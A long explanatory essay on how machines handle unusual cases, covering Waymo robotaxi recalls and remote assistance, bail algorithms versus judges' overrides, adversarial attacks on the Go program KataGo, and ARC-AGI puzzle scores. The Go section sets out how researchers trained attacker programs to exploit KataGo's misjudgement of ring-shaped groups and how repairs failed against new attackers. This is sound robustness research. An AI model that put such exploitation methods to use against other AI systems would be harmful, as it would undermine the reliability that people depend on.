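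The car therefore detected the officer, interpreted his signal correctly and obeyed it, but it failed a few seconds later. The software seems to have treated the order to stop as valid only while the officer was in view. When he disappeared, it went back to checking whether the way was clear, and the obstruction hid the one vehicle that would have kept the car stopped.

A human driver knows that an officer's order to stop holds until someone lifts it, even if a passing lorry hides the officer. If she lost sight of him for long, she would probably wait, lean forward to look for him, or creep ahead while watching for another signal. The production cars that stored road signs in memory until passing them had a simple version of this ability. An officer's signal is harder to store because it has no fixed place on the map and ends only when the officer gives another.

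Better gesture recognition would not have prevented this crash. It might help in other cases, since vision-language models did poorly on traffic gestures in Bossen's tests. But a car that reads every gesture correctly can still fail if it doesn't keep track of what the last one meant. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

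### California closes its freeways

The June recall did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo recorded eight more such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes these numbers from the second November recall, 26E086000, and adds that none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

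California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, as well as the traffic break on Interstate 280. It based the ban mainly on such entries recurring despite corrective measures, and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere in the United States. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), it had used them in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

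At the end of November 2026, Waymo's cars were still off the freeways, and the company had not finished the software remedy for the recall. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Service on city streets continues, and according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, the company is still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

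The robotaxis fail in ways that look strange to an attentive person, but the evidence doesn't show how their failure rate compares with the average driver's. A comparison needs rates for both, and the filings list only the robotaxis' failures, not the number of closures, floods and police officers that the cars dealt with correctly. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, says that most human drivers would have had no trouble with the construction zones or the officer's signals. He is probably right about most drivers, but people drive into construction zones as well, sometimes drunk or asleep.

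Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had similar trouble. Engadget reports that it recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. This was a clearer failure of perception than any in Waymo's filings.

### Asking a person far away

Waymo's cars can request *remote assistance*, which is help from a person at a distance, in some exceptional situations. As Hawkins explains, a car does this when its software can't interpret what is happening. The person then answers a question or suggests what to do, but the car still does the driving.

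Remote staff can help a robotaxi when it is standing still. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. The agent could do both from more than 1,500 miles away because neither had to happen within a second.

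Remote workers can't resolve every situation. The Machine Herald (2026) describes a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025, though its account is a machine-written summary of TechCrunch's reporting and deserves some caution. Police were directing drivers to reverse off the freeway, but the robotaxi couldn't do so. The remote worker may have understood the situation perfectly well, but apparently couldn't make the car reverse either, and called the emergency services. An officer spent about half an hour moving the car to a car park.

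Delay matters more as speed rises. At 70 mph, a car covers about 31 metres a second. If a person needs ten seconds to look at the pictures, understand them and answer, the car will have travelled more than 300 metres and may already be past the cones. It could slow down or stop while it waits, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous too. Hawkins gives this delay as one reason freeways are harder for robotaxis than city streets.

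The number of remote helpers a company needs depends on how often cars need help and how many need it at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4,000 cars are on the road and each needs a minute of help every two hours. On average, about 33 helpers would be busy, so a staff of 50 could cope. If a power cut then put out the traffic lights across a city and 500 cars needed help at once, the last of them would wait about ten minutes. Exceptional situations often affect many cars together, so a company has to staff for its worst hour as well as its average one. A tired or hurried helper can also give a wrong answer. The Streetsblog article argues that regulators should know exactly what a remote helper may authorise and how the company records it.

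A more basic limit of remote assistance is that the car must request it. In its filings on school buses, flood water and construction zones, Waymo mentions no request for help before the cars made their errors, as one would expect if the software rated its choices as good. Likewise, the sign classifier that labeled an unknown sign "bumpy road" with 94% confidence would not have triggered a request. Waymo's remedy for the construction zones includes more remote assistance once a car has entered one, which may get the car out sooner but doesn't keep it from driving in.

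### Models that reason in words

A car might need less help if its software could reason about a scene as Hogan did. A vision-language model could in principle describe the patrol cars ahead, infer that the police are holding back traffic, and conclude that the car should stay behind them. Its training data probably includes descriptions of traffic breaks, so it might not need to work this out from scratch.

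Tests give only limited support to this hope. GPT-4o handled written questions about right of way much better than pictures of junctions, and the models in *OmniTraffic* fell furthest behind people in following how a scene develops over space and time. Avoiding the crash of 8 May required this ability, because an officer's order still applied a few seconds after it was given.

These tests score answers to questions rather than driving. A model can write a sound explanation and then choose an action that doesn't follow from it, or reach the right conclusion too late. Writing out a chain of reasoning takes time, and a car on a freeway covers as many metres per second while waiting for a model as it does while waiting for a remote worker. A car could use a fast system for ordinary driving and a slower one for strange scenes, but the fast system would then have to detect that a scene is strange,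 which is as difficult as detecting when to ask a person.

### Correcting every car at once

A good argument for robotaxis, despite their failures, is that engineers can correct a software fault in every car, while a person who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Waymo sent its school-bus update to all 3,067 affected cars in 12 days in November 2025, and its construction-zone update to all 3,871 in 13 days in June 2026. No campaign could teach millions of human drivers that quickly. Waymo described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving.

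An update can spread a mistake as quickly as a correction. The school-bus fault came from an update that Waymo had distributed widely by mid-September 2025, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Finding a fault and developing a remedy take much longer than distributing the remedy. About six months passed between the crash of 8 May and the completion of the hand-signal update.

Whether a correction lasts is a separate matter, and two of these did not clearly do so.

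| Fault | First event in Waymo's account | Software remedy complete | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | More violations, and a new NHTSA inquiry |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | None in the May filing, only limits on where cars drive | Final remedy still to come at that point |
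| Officers' hand signals | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had failed. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, most of the violations that prompted it happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. These later violations may have a different cause from the one Waymo fixed, since a car can pass a school bus for many reasons. An update to a fleet can therefore remove one cause completely without ending the behaviour.

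The freeway closures are stronger evidence of recurrence, because the problem returned after two rounds of fixes. After the Phoenix events in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. In May, seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. Closures can differ in their signs, cone spacing and surrounding traffic, so software that handles one may still fail on the next. The update may still have made such entries rarer per mile, since Waymo's fleet was growing, but nobody outside the company can tell without the number of freeway miles driven before and after it.

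Rare faults are also hard to declare fixed. If a fault occurs on average once in every r miles and nothing has changed, the chance of driving m miles without seeing it is

chance of no event = e^(−m/r)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cars enter a closed lane once every 500,000 freeway miles on average. After an update, they drive 500,000 miles without doing so. There would be a 37% chance of this even if the update had done nothing. The company would need about 1.5 million miles without an incident to bring that chance down to 5%. If the incidents come in clusters, as they did on 19 April and 18 May, it would need more miles, because the cars also have to encounter enough different closures.

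Engineers can shorten the wait by replaying recorded scenes in simulation or setting up road closures on a test track. These tests work well for layouts that engineers already know about. Engineers could easily have included the traffic break on Interstate 280 on 7 November, once they knew about it.

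## Bail decisions: statistical rules against judges who see the individual

Bail courts allow a closer comparison of people and machines than Waymo's filings do. In some American courts, a judge reads an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Court records later show whether the defendants she released returned to court and whether they were arrested again. When she departs from the recommendation, her decision is called an *override*. If judges are good at spotting unusual cases, their overrides should improve on the algorithm's recommendations.

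### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl asked the underlying question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*: should an expert or a formula turn the facts about a patient into a prediction? His question was about combining facts, not collecting them, so a formula can also use an interviewer's impressions if somebody records them as numbers. A review of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), credits him with examining the arguments even-handedly, and his best-known example favours the expert.

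A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs, so she can safely ignore it and predict that he will stay at home. As with the stop sign strapped to the back of a lorry, the data lack one decisive feature. But according to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg, and so can rarely justify setting aside a valid formula.

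A short calculation shows how clear the evidence has to be. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the man will go, so the odds of his staying at home are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule says how new evidence changes those odds:

new odds of staying at home = 1/9 × (how common the evidence is when he stays ÷ how common it is when he goes)

If the observer notices only that he looks tired, and he looks tired twice as often on nights when he stays home, the odds that he will stay home become 2 to 9. There is still an 82% chance that he will go, so if she overrode the formula whenever he looked tired, she would be wrong about four times in five. Evidence justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as common on nights when he stays home as on nights when he goes. Hunches seldom meet that standard, although evidence like a broken leg easily does.

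### Why a simple formula is hard to beat

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), combined studies that compared experts with formulas and other mechanical methods on questions of human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. In many of the others, clinicians and mechanical methods were about equally accurate, so the main finding is that experts seldom beat formulas, not that formulas are far more accurate.

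A formula can beat expert intuition even if its weights aren't the best ones. A linear model is a weighted sum of the facts, for example three points for every missed court date and two for every pending charge. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes calls a linear model proper if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and improper if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition or an imitation of an expert's own predictions. Proper models beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes such as students' grades, and Dawes found that improper ones could too.

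A formula that imitates an expert can do better than the expert, even with no extra knowledge, because it is consistent. Suppose a judge's estimates of risk are right on average but vary from day to day. A third are 10 percentage points too high, a third are correct, and a third are 10 points too low. She intends to detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. A defendant with a true risk of 20% gets an estimate of 10%, 20% or 30%, so she mistakenly detains a third of such defendants. She also mistakenly releases a third of those with a true risk of 30%. A formula that used her average weights would make neither mistake.

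Judges are inconsistent, both with one another and from one day to the next, as *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) discusses. A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, but this also means a badly chosen weight distorts every case where it applies.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict what each defendant would do if released. The model combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts defendants by one attribute after another, such as age and then number of earlier arrests.

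Testing the model is harder than testing a sign reader, because the data include outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. A jailed defendant can't miss a court date, so if the model would have released him, there is no outcome to score that decision against. It is risky to assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, since the judge may have jailed him for a good reason that isn't in the data.

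Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to compare the model with judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and have the model pick the ten riskiest to jail. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them all, and can compare them with the strict judge's 80.

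In one policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A court could also choose some of each gain, but not both in full. Violent crime fell along with the other categories, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. But the simulation assumed that the model decides alone, and a real court would give its predictions to a judge who could overrule them.

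### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could do just that. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm was a simple points system, closer to Dawes's linear rules than to a neural network. It added up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, then gave separate ratings from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and the risk of a missed court date. It recommended detention for anyone rated 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants.

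The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining.

A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, which isn't a mistake about anyone's risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared those people with the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky:

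gap = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released

Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. A positive gap means the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. If she ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm and only sets a different cutoff for release, the gap is zero.

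The second rate includes people whom judges jailed, so some of the outcomes are missing. To estimate it, the researchers took all defendants at or below a given risk score, plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, and fitted a straight line, which they extended to the point where a judge would release everyone in the group. The line didn't have to go far, because many judges already released nearly all low-risk defendants. Still, the result depends heavily on this extrapolation. If the researchers had used only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

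Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than if they had chosen the same number of people at random. The version of the paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same 90% figure.

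A judge does worse than chance only if the people she detains are, on average, less risky than the people she releases. The overall figures suggest that this happened. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. That 9% is very uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points, but it provides no evidence that judges were detaining the riskiest people.

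Releasing everyone would increase total misconduct from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit it.

### What the better judges did differently

Some judges will look good by luck, so Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise, so the skill seems real. Because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, they compared judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm with all the others. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm for the weaker group and 1.5 points lower for the others.

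The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and at similar levels of risk, and they gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. Models that imitated each group from those facts alone performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. But the stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Replacing the weaker judges with their model would have put misconduct about 0.7 points above the algorithm's level instead of 3.5, which is the effect Dawes described.

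Angelova and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in private information, which the judge has and the algorithm doesn't. Some of it is in the judge's report on each defendant, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed warning signs that do predict it, such as a threat to others. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

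The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people they released hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

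The case that the stronger judges used private information rests partly on ruling out other explanations. When the researchers added facts from the reports to their imitation of these judges, those facts explained almost none of the judges' advantage, so it isn't clear what the judges were using. They probably weren't relying on an impression of the defendant in person, because judges generally decided from the paperwork before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

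The stronger judges may also have changed how defendants behaved. They set money bail less often, and were 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision before trial. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, part of these judges' success came from choosing a better form of release rather than from predicting risk more accurately. The algorithm could recommend regular check-ins, but it didn't tailor treatment to the person.

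### When an override helps

Any claim that a person should have the last word on unusual cases has to pass a similar test. An override helps only if she has relevant information that the machine lacks and acts on it in the right cases. In a task with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever she and the machine disagree, so

change in errors = number of overrides × (1 − 2p)

where p is the share of overrides in which she is right. If p is 70%, 100 overrides remove 40 errors. If it is 30%, they add 40. A machine that is right in 90% of cases leaves little room for careless overrides. If the person picked cases at random, p would be 10%, and 100 overrides would add 80 errors. She has to find cases in which the machine is much less reliable than usual.

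Bail doesn't fit this formula exactly, because jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one are different kinds of error. But the formula helps explain how two groups of judges can override equally often with opposite results, since being selective means choosing the right cases to override, not just overriding rarely.

The driver who reads "Road gone, use field" passes the test because she can use words that the car's classifier can't. A driver who ignores a speed limit because the road looks fast has no such information if the car has read the limit correctly. Other overrides are harder to judge. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other people did, perhaps because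 they knew more.

People also need feedback to learn which information is worth acting on. A judge who jails a defendant unnecessarily never sees how the defendant would have behaved if released, and may go on believing that a missing telephone number is a warning sign. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the defendants they released went on to commit misconduct, which would help with mistaken releases but not with mistaken detentions.

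The human advantage may also be temporary. The algorithm lacked many of the facts in the report only because its designers left them out, and the researchers propose adding the ones that good judges use. An observer who sees a broken leg has an advantage only until someone adds broken legs to the formula, though it will always leave out other rare events.

### What a judge weighs besides risk

A judge may consider more than whether a defendant will miss a court date. She may care more about violence than about missed hearings, want to treat racial groups fairly, or hesitate to jail a small child's only parent. An algorithm that ignores these concerns could predict misconduct well and still make worse decisions.

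In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which partly answers this objection. Judges may have other aims anyway, so the researchers checked several. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer to white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have traded accuracy for fairness.

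Neither these checks nor any prediction can settle how many people a court should jail, because that depends on how much harm jail does and how much risk the public should accept. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. The comparison holds each judge's rate fixed, which leaves that choice to the judge. It also wouldn't work for sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once.

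Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because they depend partly on where the police patrol. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more readily than in another for the same behaviour, an algorithm that predicts arrests accurately will rate people from the first neighbourhood as riskier.

### Overrides and blame

Judges may also follow or reject a recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes how adding recommendations changed bail decisions in Kentucky even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so the judges had no new information about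 the defendant's risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the negative consequences a decision can have for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Following the algorithm more often should have made decisions less accurate if the judges' usual overrides rested on good private information, and more accurate if those overrides were mostly mistakes. The small change in misconduct supports neither explanation, though the period before an election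 may be too short to reveal a modest effect.

People can also fail to override when they should. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised American immigration officers on whether to detain people. After June 2017, the tool no longer recommended release, so recommendations to detain became much more common. Officers overrode these recommendations only slightly more than before. If they had been weighing each case for themselves, they would probably have started to disagree with the tool far more often, unless the people they were assessing had also become much riskier. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

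## Go positions and puzzles made to be unfamiliar

The designers of the bail algorithm could improve it by adding the facts that good judges notice. Perhaps every machine similarly loses its weakness on atypical cases as it improves. The board game Go is evidence against this, because a program far stronger than any person loses to a strategy that wouldn't fool an amateur. The ARC-AGI puzzles are evidence for it. The AI researcher François Chollet designed them so that earlier examples would help very little, yet the best machine score on the newest version rose in six months from under 1% to either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test set-up.

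### How a player captures stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group with five liberties can survive four more enemy moves, so its owner can often play elsewhere before defending it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

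KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when researchers attacked it, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search follows promising moves several turns ahead and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Programmers measure search in "visits", and more visits make the program stronger. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo becomes better than any person at about 64 visits per move.

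### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would respond. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and retrained the attacker, it learned to capture groups that form a closed ring.

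The attacker first places a few stones that look doomed. KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker slowly builds a wall around the ring. In one game, the attacker began the wall at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. The team's Go expert judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

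| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

The attacker is a poor Go player. It ranked as a novice on a public server and lost to a member of the team who was new to the game. KataGo would easily beat that team member, so the attacker's wins reflect a specific weakness in KataGo's play.

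People can exploit this weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

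### What KataGo gets wrong about rings

Rings are rare in normal games, for amateurs as well as for KataGo. But an amateur can count a group's liberties in the same way whatever its shape. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network can count the same liberty more than once when a group forms a ring. Each layer of the network combines information from neighbouring crossings, so information about a liberty has to pass along the group from stone to stone. On a ring, it may return to where it started, and the network can't distinguish it from information about a new liberty. To use invented numbers, if a ring had four liberties and the network counted each of them three times, KataGo would evaluate the ring as if it had twelve and would not defend it.

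When Wang and colleagues altered one or two stones to break the ring, KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically, even though the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. This is evidence that the closed shape matters, but it doesn't prove that the network counts liberties repeatedly. KataGo also receives liberty counts from hand-written code, so it makes the mistake even though it has some of the information needed to avoid it.

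### Why training games did not expose the mistake

KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the winner better and to imitate the moves that the search preferred. When KataGo leaves a ring undefended in training, its opponent uses the same network, which also wrongly rates the ring as safe, so it doesn't attack. The ring survives, and the result of the game reinforces the mistake. Against a good opponent, KataGo would lose the ring and learn from the loss. Self-play can therefore give a rare position the wrong label, whereas the sign classifiers had correct labels for rare cases but too few examples of them.

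*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looks for such wrong labels in games, including Connect Four, where every position can be evaluated perfectly. It counts positions where a player should have lost but went on to win the training game, and finds that self-play produces them. The paper concludes that "superhuman play is not the same as perfect play". In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops well before reaching one.

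Tseng and colleagues also think self-play is the likely cause, though they haven't proved it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the ring strategy works against at least five other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so a bug in KataGo's code is unlikely to explain its success.

### Repairs that stop the last attack

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with rings of stones to start 0.08% of KataGo's training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new version of KataGo that used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

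Wu added more positions. Tseng and colleagues tested the later versions, and two fixes of their own, by training new attackers against each.

| Repair | How the new attacker wins | Visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, to December 2023 | A new kind of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings, to May 2024 | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
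| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | A ring with several small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the two-stone attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to recapture one. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, and the attacker arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. KataGo's input marks forbidden moves, so here too it had the information it needed.

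Over the nine rounds, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker against the program, then retrained the program with 18% of its games against that attacker. The final program could beat the eight earlier attackers, but the ninth still won 42% of its games. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The retraining therefore protected the program against some attacks when it had time to search. Similarly, the 65% in the table fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

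The different network was a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly without having to pass information between neighbours. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against this network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so passing information between neighbours is probably not the whole problem. *ResTNet* (2024) mixes the two types of network and reports that the original attacker's average success rate fell significantly from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues note that this hybrid is more robust but still misjudges some rings. The original attacker is also an easy test, since other repairs had largely stopped it and then failed against new attackers.

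A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wondered whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or a huge number of weaknesses. Later results don't clearly support either possibility. Most of the reliable attacks use a ring, which suggests a single misconception, but training on many rings hasn't removed it. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend, while KataGo seems to learn each variant without learning the general idea.

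This is strong evidence that a machine can be superhuman on average and still have a serious weakness, but much weaker evidence that such weaknesses matter when nobody is looking for them. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Against opponents who simply try to play well, KataGo remains far better than any person.

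### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The Go attacker searched for one situation that KataGo couldn't handle, whereas every one of Chollet's puzzles is designed to be unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and its successor ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

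Suppose the first grids contain blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grids, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the others are unchanged. The new grid contains outlines of other shapes, one with a small gap at a corner. Most people would see that they should fill the closed outlines and leave the one with the gap empty. The next puzzle might depend on symmetry or counting, so the solution to this one wouldn't help much. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of the series as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

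AI systems have become much better at these puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the winner of the 2024 contest reached 55.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and the winner of the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, reached 24%. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that even carefully made sets of fixed puzzles can become vulnerable to overfitting when developers gather training data aimed at them.

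### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets a grid and some controls but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try the controls, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a route. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version in which each game had eight to ten levels, and every new level added something to learn.

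People without any training solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. But the machines' percentages measure more than whether they finish. For each completed level, the score is

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A machine that needs 100 actions where the human standard is 10 therefore scores 1%. At launch, the standard was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 20 actions and a typical player needed 30, the typical player would score 44% on the level. So a score below 1% is very poor, but an average person would also score less than 100%.

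| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | 0.50% | |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The best score reported at release was 0.37%, which a revision in April raised to 0.50%. The September scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In late October, the news site EconoTimes still reported the same two scores for Astra.

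### New rules, familiar games or better memory

Astra solved games that ARC Prize had kept out of its public set, and with its developer's memory management it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median covers only people who completed the level, so the comparison doesn't favour Astra. Astra also wrote down the rules it discovered in a compact notation of its own. These scores may mean that machines can now handle novelty. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. The games are small, always respond to the same action in the same way, and have a definite goal.

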